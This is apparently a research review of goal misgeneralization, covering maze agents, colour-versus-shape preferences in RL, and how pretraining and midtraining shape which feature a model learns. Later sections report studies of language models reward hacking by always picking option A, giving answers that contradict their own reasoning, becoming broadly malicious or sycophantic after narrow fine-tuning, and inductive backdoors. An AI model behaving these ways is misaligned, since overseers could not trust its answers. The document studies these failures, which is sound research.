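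The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese shouldn't matter to a mouse that simply wants to reach the cheese quickly. Because it did matter, the researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby attracts the mouse, regardless of how long the path is. This distance had the expected effect in only nine of the 13 networks they checked, which were trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. The distance between cheese and corner and the number of steps had the expected effect in all 13.

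### Evidence from inside the maze network

Mini and colleagues also looked for the two goals inside the network. About halfway through it, they found that 11 of 128 channels (grids of activations, each produced by one detector) tracked the cheese's position. Raising a single activation in one of these channels often made the mouse go to the corresponding part of the maze, although this worked less well for places far from its usual route to the corner.

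To check what these channels contributed, they replaced the activations in all 11 with activations recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place. The channels therefore affected the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

The researchers could also change the mouse's behaviour by adding or subtracting activation vectors. They made a "cheese vector" by taking the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go to the cheese. They made a "top-right vector" similarly, by comparing a maze with a version whose path extended further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to that corner. Turner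 reports that the two vectors can be combined, which suggests that the network handles the two goals at least partly separately.

The evidence is weaker for a separate corner goal than for a cheese goal, because subtracting the top-right vector did not make the mouse less likely to go to the corner. It is also debatable whether these channels represent a goal. A reader of the original post suggested that they might just encode the network's belief about where the cheese is. The researchers replied that by "motivation" they meant any part of the computation that draws the mouse towards the cheese.

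*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* examined the last convolutional layer, where some channels seem to signal a direction. When channel 121 was highly active, the mouse nearly always went up. In mazes with the cheese in the region used in training, up was almost always the way to the cheese. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of cases, but up led to the cheese in only 39% and to the corner in the other 61%.

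Switching this channel off raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52% in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right, which shows that the channel affects behaviour. But a mouse rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right, so weakening almost any tendency to go up might have helped. The post doesn't establish why the channel responds to the corner. Its author guesses that the mouse first learned to go to the corner and then began to learn about the cheese, and that training ended before the old goal had disappeared.

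Trim and Grayston also tested whether the mouse treats the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. They placed the mouse in the corner, with the cheese at the bottom left. If the corner were an intermediate goal, the mouse should then have headed for the cheese, but the probability that it moved left, towards the cheese, was less than 10%. This is evidence against the idea, though again from only one maze.

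### Does one feature simply win?

The maze results partly support the idea that a single feature determines what the agent pursues. According to Mini and colleagues, the networks trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region did not pursue cheese outside the top right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese never moved during training, the corner almost completely determined where the mouse went. With larger training regions, the mouse also pursued cheese elsewhere, but the corner still influenced its choices.

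Reaching the corner no longer guaranteed the reward for the 5 × 5 network, so it is not a clean test of two equally predictive features. Going to the cheese would have earned the full reward in every training maze. If training selected the goals that earn the most reward and used ease of learning only to break ties, it should have favoured the cheese over the corner. However, heading for the top right and going to the cheese if it is near there would have worked just as well in training. The mouse's behaviour is closer to this combined rule than to either simple goal. A designer who lists only "cheese" and "corner" as possible outcomes would miss this rule.

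Brown and Young found further evidence that an agent can value several features at once. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in 8 × 8 mazes, most of them in two stages with a different goal in each. They then offered each agent pairs of objects and gave every object a score, so that the probability of choosing object A over object B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B))).

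Scores were fitted to some of the pairs, and for 89.7% of the remaining pairs they correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, but they varied in strength. A score difference of 1 means that the agent chooses the preferred object 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 means 95%.

Features of the first goal also kept some of their value after the second stage of training, even when the second goal did not include them. This makes it more plausible that the maze network kept an early tendency to move toward the corner. However, Brown and Young changed which object earned the reward, whereas the mouse's reward stayed the same throughout.

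If several features influence an agent, the result of a conflict test also depends on which levels are used. The mouse controlled by the 5 × 5 network was less likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was far from the top right corner. A test with the cheese mostly near that corner would therefore find less misgeneralization than a test with the cheese mostly in the bottom left, even in the same network.

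## Does colour really beat shape?

In the coin and cheese experiments, an object competed with a location. In the yellow-line maze of Langosco and colleagues, two visible properties of one object competed, colour and shape. The yellow diagonal line appeared in a random spot during training, so the agent couldn't learn to find it by location. When tested with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In the version the team first presented in 2021, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always chose the star, so the preference for the matching colour didn't depend on one pair of drawings.

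The 89% figure excludes mazes where the agent had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The researchers mention no matching exclusion for mazes where the gem blocked the way to the line. In those mazes, an agent seeking the line would have touched the gem first, so the figure may somewhat overstate the preference for the gem.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents and traced much of their preference for colour over shape to the way images encode colour. They also found that the preference could change with the random seed. A preference for colour in one experiment therefore may not mean that colour is generally easier to learn than shape.

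### Lines that vanish

The Procgen maze is drawn at 512 × 512 pixels, but the agent receives a version shrunk to 64 × 64. In a maze of 25 × 25 squares, each square is then two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that in 100 random levels, shrinking removed the line completely about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that remained covered one to four pixels.

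This difference in visibility favours the gem. Suppose the two objects vanish independently, and an agent with no preference goes to whichever one it can see, choosing at random if it sees both or neither. It sees only the gem in 40% of levels and only the line in 10%. In the other 50% it chooses at random, so it reaches the gem in 65% of levels. An agent that takes the gem whenever it is visible would reach it in about 85%. The agent in the original experiment therefore probably did prefer the gem, but its 89% should be compared with a baseline nearer 65% than 50%.

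Shrinking also hides shape during training, since a single yellow pixel could come from a line or a gem. The original experiment therefore couldn't show that shape is hard to learn when an agent can see it clearly. The goal was invisible in about half of the levels, so the agent may also have learned a search routine, such as following the left-hand wall.

Two smaller flaws were that the line and the gem were slightly different yellows and that the red line had a few yellow pixels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew both objects in the eight colours made by setting each of the red, green and blue values to 0 or 255. They fixed the maze at 5 × 5 squares, which made each square nearly 13 pixels wide, and removed dead ends so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. These changes cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes.

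The first agent trained in the new maze still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so vanishing lines were not the only cause of the preference.

### Why 80% counts as a full preference

The researchers trained 100 agents to reach the yellow line, changing only the seed, which determined the initial weights and the training levels. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. They checked that the agents were still competent by measuring how many steps each took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one moving at random.

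They measured preference by how often an agent reached a particular object first. But an agent can touch one object by accident on its way to another. To find out how often this happens, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first in about 20% of levels, so an agent that always heads for the gem would reach it first in about 80%.

If an agent heads for the gem in a share p of levels and for the line in the rest, its expected score for the gem is

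0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p.

A score of 65% would therefore mean that the agent headed for the gem three quarters of the time. A score well above 80% suggests that it steers around the other object. The original 89% can't be read this way, because it was measured in different mazes and excludes some of the accidental contacts.

A score of 50% is harder to interpret, because the agent might choose at random or might value both objects equally and go to the nearer one. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn and colleagues (2023) found that agents in another simple environment generally pursued a mixture of goals and often made inexplicable choices. The paper suggests that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues.

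### Changing the colour of the other line

When the alternative was a red line, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem and reached it competently, though several had no preference. When the line was green instead, many of the same agents chose it over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape, while others still chose the gem. With a blue line, the agents preferred the gem, but some became less competent.

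If the agents had simply been looking for something yellow, replacing red with green should have made no difference. It did because the image stores yellow as red and green together, in two separate colour channels. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | line | line | nothing |
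| Yellow gem | gem | gem | nothing |
| Red line | line | nothing | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line | nothing |
| Blue line | nothing | nothing | line |

An agent that finds its goal through the green channel alone can seem to prefer colour in one test and shape in another. During training, it learns to approach a bright line in that channel. If the test offers a yellow gem and a red line, only the gem appears in the green channel, so the agent goes to the gem and seems to prefer colour. If the test offers a yellow gem and a green line, both objects are equally bright in the green channel, but the line exactly matches the pattern that led to reward, so the agent goes to the line and seems to prefer shape. An agent that relied on the red channel would give the opposite results.

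An agent can also use both channels. As an illustration, suppose it scores an object by giving weight r to the red channel and g to the green one, with r + g = 1. A line gets full marks for its outline and a gem gets a fraction m. The yellow gem then scores m, the red line r and the green line g:

- If m = 0.6, r = 0.2 and g = 0.8, the agent prefers the green line to the gem and the gem to the red line.
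- If m = 0.6 and r = g = 0.5, it prefers the gem to either line and appears to follow colour.
- If m = 0.4 and r = g = 0.5, it prefers either line to the gem and appears to follow shape.

The agent's apparent preference therefore depends on which channels it uses and how similar a gem and a line look to it. Replacing the gem with a more line-like object could make the same agent seem to favour colour more strongly.

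### Black backgrounds

The channel explanation alone doesn't account for why many agents preferred the green line to the gem but few preferred the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures caused the difference. The textures' colours aren't evenly distributed across the three channels, so a line could stand out more clearly in one channel than in another.

They trained 100 new agents with plain black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. The difference also disappeared with grey backgrounds, where the lines are visible in all three channels, although more agents lost competence. This supports their suspicion that the backgrounds had influenced which channel the agents learned to use.

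The researchers also offered the black-background agents a choice between a red line and a green line. On black, removing the green channel from a yellow line leaves a red line, and removing the red channel leaves a green one, so this choice comes close to directly testing which channel an agent relies on. The agents split roughly evenly. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

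Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary. That description fits the black backgrounds better than the textured ones, where the green channel seems to have had an advantage.

They then used each agent's preference for the green line over the red one to predict its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. Channel preference accounted for just over half of the variation (R² = 0.56). Agents that relied on green tended to look as if they preferred colour, as the channel explanation predicts. But both choices included a red line, so any other peculiarity in how an agent treated red lines would also have strengthened the relationship. Some agents may have had such a peculiarity, because those that preferred the red line to the green one lost some competence, while those that preferred the green line did not.

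The researchers had expected a closer relationship. In the scoring example, two agents with the same channel weights can differ in how much they value the gem's outline. Agent-8894, named after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. That order requires g > r > m, which would make the agent unusually sensitive to shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek similarly suggest that it may have learned the line's shape and had a weaker preference for green.

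### Differences between seeds

To look for rarer behaviour, the researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three colour channels, so agents can detect it in more ways. They tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels per pair.

Another colour-against-shape test used a white gem and a yellow line. Of the 512 agents, only Agent-439 strongly preferred the gem while remaining highly capable, so the preference for colour that most agents had shown with a yellow goal and a red line almost disappeared. One likely reason is that a yellow line keeps two of the three colour channels of a white line, while a red line keeps only one of the two channels of a yellow line.

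Other agents were also unusual. Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both objects were single-channel lines. Two agents did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Agent-2505 had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.

A search through 512 agents will turn up some odd results by chance, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider one apparent inconsistency almost certainly a statistical artefact. But each test used 1,000 levels, so the standard error of a score is at most about 1.6 percentage points, and chance variation between test levels can't explain the strong preferences.

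Langosco and colleagues tried several seeds and got consistent results. Most of the retrained agents also agreed when the alternative was a red line, but not when the line was green. A few seeds could easily miss such disagreement. If 30% of agents preferred the green line, a researcher who trained only three would have a 34% chance of finding none that did.

### Is "colour" the right description?

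Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the argument that a network should be expected to prefer colour, because colour is present in the input while the network has to learn to detect shape. They cite *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, in which classifiers favoured colour, and Hermann and Lampinen's decoding results are also consistent with the argument. Alternatively, "colour" may misdescribe what the maze agents learned.

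The green-line result favours the second interpretation. An agent that had learned to look for yellow would treat red and green lines alike, but many agents did not. The argument about direct access may still be partly right, because brightness in one channel is even more directly available than yellow, which requires the network to combine channels. The agents may have learned this simpler feature first and had little need to learn anything else.

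The agents also learned something about shape. To an agent that uses only the green channel, a yellow gem and a green line differ only in shape, and many agents preferred the line. "Colour beats shape" therefore leaves out which part of the colour they detected and that shape influenced their choices.

One result is hard to reconcile with the channel explanation. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background and expected no goal misgeneralization, because the line appeared only in the red channel. Given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem. The yellow line is identical to the training goal in the red channel, so an agent using only that channel should have chosen the line.

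Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this. In other tests, the same agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. If the agents had learned to avoid green, the green in a yellow line could have made it less attractive. The agents would then have learned something closer to "red without green", which is a more genuine colour preference. The researchers did not test this.

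They claim to have explained only part of the original behaviour. Their simplified maze may not have been varied enough for agents to learn meaningful generalizations, and they expect more complex agents that use vision to have some preference between colour and shape. The channel effect may also be limited to toy environments, since real images rarely contain pure one- or two-channel colours. They warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold after retraining with a different seed.

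### Colour and shape in other agents

Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, found a colour preference in a very different environment. Their agent moved around a simulated 3D room containing two objects. It received a one-word instruction, then a reward of 10 for bumping into the right object or −10 for the wrong one. Some words named colours and others named shapes. A few were ambiguous, such as "dax", which always referred to a black pencil. Black objects and pencils appeared nowhere else in training, so colour and shape predicted the reward equally well.

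In the test, the agent received the word "dax" and had to choose between, for example, a blue pencil and a black fork. An agent that had learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly preferred the matching colour. One that had learned eight of each also preferred colour. The agent clearly preferred shape only after the researchers taught it 20 shape words and no colour words.

Hill and colleagues suggest that colour had an advantage because the agent received it directly in the red, green and blue values. But the objects rotated, so a pencil's outline kept changing while its colour varied only slightly. The advantage may therefore have come partly from how the environment presented the two features. The researchers also reported only the best five of 16 training runs, so the results give little indication of how much the preference varied across runs.

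Previous training mattered too. Ritter and colleagues had earlier found a shape bias in convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Hill and colleagues attribute that bias to ImageNet having many more categories based on shape than on colour. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) found that even simple networks can develop a shape bias from relatively few categories and examples.

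Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced maze agents more than colour did, even though the agents had no such vocabulary training. The result depended on which features were used. An agent trained to reach a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, whereas one trained to reach a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

Brown and Young also fitted a model to the choices of all 298 agents in their full study, including agents whose training mazes contained a second, unrewarded object. The model estimated how strongly each feature affected what the agents learned to pursue. These are its values for the features used in training goals:

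| Feature | Estimated strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.9 |
| Ring | 6.1 |
| Plus | 6.1 |
| Blue | 4.8 |
| Red | 4.5 |
| Diamond | 3.5 |
| Black | 1.6 |

Agents trained on black goals generalized by shape rather than colour, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Brown and Young attribute the general preference for shape to a bias in convolutional networks. That can't fully explain it, because Langosco et al. and Hill et al. also used convolutional networks for their agents. Visibility may partly explain why the results differ from those of the original yellow-line experiment. Brown and Young drew each object in a square of 16 × 16 pixels, large enough to show its outline, whereas the visible objects in the original maze covered at most four pixels.

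Each of their agents used a single seed, so chance could partly explain the contrast between the red cross and the red diamond. In the fitted values, which draw on many more agents, red is also weaker than the cross but stronger than the diamond. A designer using this maze could therefore find that shape beats colour or the reverse, depending on the training goal's shape.

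## How does pretraining change which feature wins?

A pretrained model has learned from a large collection of images or text before researchers fine-tune it (train it further) on an ambiguous task. This makes some features easy for it to use from the start, so a ranking of features by how easily networks learn them from scratch may not hold.

In the two-weight model, a head start can change which feature wins. At a scale ratio of 4, the shortcut supplied 94% of the output when both weights started at zero. If pretraining has instead left the core weight at 0.6, the core feature already supplies 60% of the correct output. The shortcut is still faster to learn, but only the remaining 40% is left to learn. The shortcut takes 16/17 of that, or about 38 percentage points, and the core feature finishes with 62%.

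Pretraining can also change how strongly each feature shows in the activations passed to later layers. With the dog and cat photographs, pretraining reversed which feature the network relied on more.

### Texture and shape in image classifiers

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos and Michaelis, 2018) tested classifiers on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Given a picture of a cat with elephant skin, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet assigned "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, whereas people tend to go by shape. The same architecture learned to use shape when it trained on a stylized version of ImageNet, in which texture is a poor guide to the object.

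Hermann and Chen (2019) found in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* that networks trained on images with conflicting cues learned to classify by shape at least as easily as by texture. Changing the architecture or the training objective had only a small effect on the texture preference of ImageNet models. Cropping the training images less aggressively and adding colour distortion, noise and blur led the networks to classify by shape in most cases where the two cues conflicted. Cropping probably matters because a tight crop can remove an animal's outline but leave much of its fur.

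These results also differ from those in untrained networks, where Hermann and Lampinen found shape easier to decode than texture. Shape can remain decodable in ImageNet models that classify by texture, so training on ImageNet doesn't necessarily erase it. However, ImageNet doesn't make the two cues equally predictive, so availability may not be the only cause of the preference for texture. This preference doesn't contradict the shape bias that Ritter and colleagues found in ImageNet networks, because they compared shape with colour.

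All this evidence comes from classification networks that are several years old. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested newer vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, on a range of misleading cues. Fine-tuning on varied examples of such cues helped the models with cues they had not seen, but lowered their accuracy on ordinary images. Adding ordinary images to the training set recovered much of the lost accuracy. The study didn't compare texture with shape, so it doesn't show whether newer models share the older networks' preference between the two.

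### Representing a feature and preferring it

With language models, researchers have varied the amount of pretraining directly. For *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, an early language model, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also used the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then fine-tuned each model to sort sentences into two classes.

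Each of their 20 ambiguous tasks paired a linguistic feature with a surface feature. In one task, every positive training sentence had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Negative sentences had an "-ing" verb only in a subordinate clause and did not contain "the". The test sentences separated the two features and used different sentence templates, so memorizing the training sentences would not help.

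The researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic labels. If a model follows the linguistic feature in a share p of the test sentences, equally often in both classes, the score is

linguistic bias score = 2p − 1.

A model that always follows the linguistic feature scores 1, and one that always follows the surface feature scores −1.

As a control, Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned the models on each feature alone. Most models did almost perfectly, even after little pretraining, but those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words struggled to learn two linguistic features. The researchers excluded failed controls from the main comparison. Yet when a linguistic feature and a surface feature both fitted the data, the 12 models pretrained on less data favoured the surface feature overall. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred the linguistic feature,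 and even it often followed the surface feature.

They then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with examples that supported only the linguistic feature. More pretraining reduced the number of these examples a model needed:

| Words of pretraining | Share of examples at which the linguistic feature began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million | above 1%, if at all |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
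| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion | already under way at 0% |

The models thus spent most of pretraining learning to prefer features they could already represent. A designer who checked only whether a model could learn each feature alone would often have expected it to favor neither. Lovering and colleagues' description-length measure can detect differences that this check misses.

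The last step, from 1 billion to 30 billion words, changed more than the quantity of data. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web text that the other models had not been trained on, and the researchers considered smaller networks for the smaller datasets. The results also depended on which features were paired. Without any extra examples, most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, but they strongly preferred title case to the linguistic features.

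### Prompts that fit two rules

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights. Any preference between two rules must then come from earlier training or from the prompt itself. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, another classification study, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models 16 labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews. The researchers then asked the model to label positive restaurant reviews and negative film reviews.

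They compared the original GPT-3 with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Both strongly preferred sentiment to most alternatives, including topic, length and the presence of the word "food". Neither had a clear preference between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion it mentioned.

The models differed when the intended task was to judge whether one sentence implied another. When the label also matched the genre (government documents or fiction), the original model followed genre in 87.9% of cases where genre and implication conflicted, compared with 28.7% for text-davinci-002. Instruction training may have exposed the newer model to similar tasks, but its pretraining data also differed.

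Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward the less obvious feature. On average, 30.5% of text-davinci-002's answers followed this feature before any intervention. Changing half of the examples to show which feature determined the answer raised the share to 51.6%. Adding a short explanation of the rule after each example had a larger effect, raising the share from 30.5% to 64.3%.

Descriptions worked best for features related to a text's meaning. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words related to genre raised the rate of following genre from 28.7% to 95.5%. Doing the same for word overlap between the sentences slightly lowered the rate of following that feature, from 39.2% to 36.0%. Instructions also had little effect on the original GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

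### The same examples after different midtraining

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues kept the ambiguous examples the same and changed the documents the model was trained on beforehand. They did this through midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning. The documents described AI dispatchers who assign jobs to crews in an invented trading port. In one version, the dispatchers follow a charter that favours qualified crews with the fewest recent jobs, while in the other they choose the cheapest crews. Because the charter's rule doesn't depend on cost, the researchers could set prices that made the two rules agree or conflict.

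After midtraining on 190 million tokens (pieces of text), the models were trained to follow instructions and then fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments for which both rules gave the same answer. In tests where the rules gave different answers, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if its midtraining documents were about the charter, and chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time if they were about cost. The fine-tuning examples were identical, so the midtraining documents determined which rule the model followed.

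This preference was easy to reverse. When the researchers replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite rule, charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first model, and cost-following fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The other 98% of assignments gave no evidence about which rule was right, so all the evidence that distinguished the rules pointed against the midtraining.

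The effect of charter midtraining also depended on the training method that followed. In a Gemma model trained to imitate the ambiguous assignments, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34%. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8%, and models with and without charter midtraining both mostly chose the cheapest crews. With written reasoning, models sometimes quoted the charter before choosing against it. Asking a model about its rule didn't reliably show how it would choose either, since the charter-trained GLM models endorsed the charter in conversation about equally often with or without the 2% of conflicting examples.

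This experiment comes closer to testing goals than sorting sentences does, because the model had to choose an action. Baines and colleagues measured how much it would pay to follow the charter. After fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples, the model kept following the charter as the price rose, but it became much more sensitive to price after training on the conflicting examples. Each decision took a single reply, with no environment to explore, and most conditions used only one seed. The smallest model tested, Gemma-3-4b, showed no effect of midtraining at any dose. Baines and colleagues also report that the midtraining effects studied in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tended to disappear after the models were trained to reason.

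### When the right answer is always A

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a language-model testbed closer to CoinRun. Its training questions were school maths problems turned into multiple choice, with the correct answer always at option A. Reinforcement learning rewarded the models for choosing the correct answer, so solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. In the 135 test questions, the correct answer was in a random position.

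Many models learned to choose answers by position instead of solving the problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on 99% of test questions and got about 26% right, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled answers. Larger Qwen2.5 models kept solving the problems, but size alone didn't prevent position-based answers, since Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time.

Pretraining may have helped the larger Qwen models by making the solution easy to reach, but the study doesn't isolate this effect. The training schedule also favoured the proxy. The models first practised giving only a letter, then gave the letter before their reasoning, and reasoned first only in the final stage. Early in training, a model that needed written steps to solve a problem couldn't use them, but it could choose A without them.

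Some models still solved problems correctly in their reasoning but then chose the wrong option. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated 2, which was option D, and chose A. A second language model judged that 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's test responses combined reasoning that supported the right answer with a wrong choice. A stricter check, which compared the final number in the reasoning with the correct answer, put the figure at 19%, so the true rate is uncertain.

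Mishra and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralization, and the intact reasoning fits the part of the definition that requires a model to keep its skills. The task is still a choice among four labels, but the habit of choosing A did spread beyond maths. On 50 questions from other subjects, Qwen2.5-1.5B's average rate of choosing A rose from 27% to 77%. After 200 further training steps with shuffled answers, the model still chose A on about 84% of those questions in two of its three seeds.

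A classifier can also learn a proxy during fine-tuning despite a pretrained preference for a meaningful feature. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned a model only on restaurant reviews that were positive and mentioned ambiance, or were negative and didn't mention it. The model learned to predict sentiment from mentions of ambiance, whereas Si and colleagues' prompted models usually relied on sentiment rather than individual words. The two studies used different models and words, so this isn't a controlled comparison of prompting and fine-tuning.

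A test limited to two features may miss other rules that a pretrained model could learn. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on data in which sentence structure coincided with subject area. It listed possible outcomes, including that the models would associate individual words with the subject area or memorize particular entities or prompts.

### Two traits in every reply

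Fine-tuning doesn't always force a choice between features. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals when answering unrelated questions. A reply can have both traits at once, so this experiment doesn't test a goal or a classification rule.

The researchers could choose which habit the model kept by describing the other one during training. When every example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model replied in English once the instruction was removed, often still in capitals. When the instruction described the capitals instead, the model kept replying in Spanish. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) also pursued selective learning, by intervening on a model's activations during training.

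Tan and colleagues suggest that an instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. This resembles gradient starvation. If the instruction already makes Spanish likely, the Spanish words produce little error to learn from, while the capitals still produce a lot.

An instruction can only do this if the model understands it. In another experiment, the researchers first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on one of these invented associations worked only after the model had learned it, so earlier training determined whether the same words could change what the model learned.

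A different paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), applied the idea to classification. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to rate reviews in which sentiment coincided with an irrelevant concept, and added tags that made the concept easier to learn. During training, they instructed the model to rely on that concept. The best such instruction recovered most of the accuracy otherwise lost when they later reversed the correlation. Instructions that named the wrong concept helped much less.

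*Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* offers another explanation for part of the effect. If every training example contains the same instruction, the model may learn to show the trait only when it sees that instruction, so removing it at test time would hide the trait. Tan and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions did not prevent unwanted behaviour in a model trained on insecure code, so the meaning of the instruction matters, but this doesn't rule out some conditional learning.

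### Narrow lessons and general ones

Fine-tuning on insecure code is the best-known example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code when asked for code", and a general one, "act maliciously". *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the two as coinciding features, the coding task and the persona of someone who would write such code.

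It describes a model's reply y to a prompt x as a mixture over personas p:

P(y | x) = Σ P(p | x) · P(y | x, p).

Fine-tuning can make insecure code more likely by increasing the weight of a malicious persona that the model learned in pretraining, which also changes its replies to other prompts. A narrow solution would teach the helpful persona to write insecure code without changing its other behavior. If the model already has a malicious persona, increasing that persona's weight may be easier. Presenting the same kind of code as educational material removes the malicious implication, and models trained on that version don't become broadly misaligned.

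Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned models with different learning schedules to look for alternative solutions. They found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the idea that the narrow solution is harder to reach, though a limited search can't show that it is. A model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning also predicted how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Where misalignment appears therefore seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

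*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment appears across model families and sizes, but says the reason it generalizes so broadly is contested. Unintended cues in the data can mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few harmless examples seemed to repair misaligned models almost at once, but differences in response length largely explained the result. After the researchers equalized the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models.

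The narrow data needn't be harmful. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training on unpopular tastes in art and music, and *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* found that models can extend other unusual behaviours far beyond a narrow dataset. In *Selective generalization*, Gemma-2b-it was trained on problems about greatest common divisors, some of which asked it to confirm a user's answer. It became sycophantic (too ready to agree with users), although the data contained no sycophantic examples. If the users' answers were always right, agreeing without checking the arithmetic would have earned the same training score as checking it. These studies measure general tendencies in a model's replies, which go beyond classification but don't show a model pursuing a goal in an environment.

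### Describing the goal to an agent

A designer could use a pretrained model's knowledge of language to tell an agent which feature matters. *Masked IRL* (2025) does this for robots that learn a reward function from human demonstrations. The reward, r(s | ℓ), depends on the state, s, and a language instruction, ℓ. The instruction also indicates which parts of the state are relevant, so the method can filter out the rest. In the star maze, "go to the star" would mark the star's position as relevant and the corner as irrelevant, even though every demonstration ended at both.

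Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, use a language model to obtain the missing evidence. The language model examines the agent's policy during training and identifies situations where it might fail. The researchers then place the agent in those situations and train a new reward model on the language model's preferences between behaviours. In the maze, they could move the star away from the corner, and the language model could prefer paths that reach the star.

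Starace's master's thesis, *Addressing Goal Misgeneralization with Natural Language Interfaces* (2023), also approached the problem through better task specification. It linked goal misgeneralization to causal confusion, in which a learner mistakes something that accompanies the right action for the reason to take it.

All three approaches concern agents' goals rather than classification, and they depend on connecting the words to the right features of the environment. Hill and colleagues' agent, for example, had to learn that connection from its rewards.

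## How far does the choice of features decide the result?

Experimenters usually report goal misgeneralization as the share of conflict tests in which agents follow the proxy. When two features coincide throughout training, that share depends on which feature the agents prefer and which one the designer calls intended.

### One preference, two failure rates

In Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line maze, agents chose the yellow gem over the red line in 89% of conflict tests. The same choices give a misgeneralization rate of 89% if the designer wanted lines, but about 11% if the designer wanted yellow objects.

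Suppose agents follow colour in a share p of tests and shape in the rest. Their failure rate is p when shape is the intended feature and 1 − p when colour is. The average over the two labellings is

½ · [p + (1 − p)] = ½.

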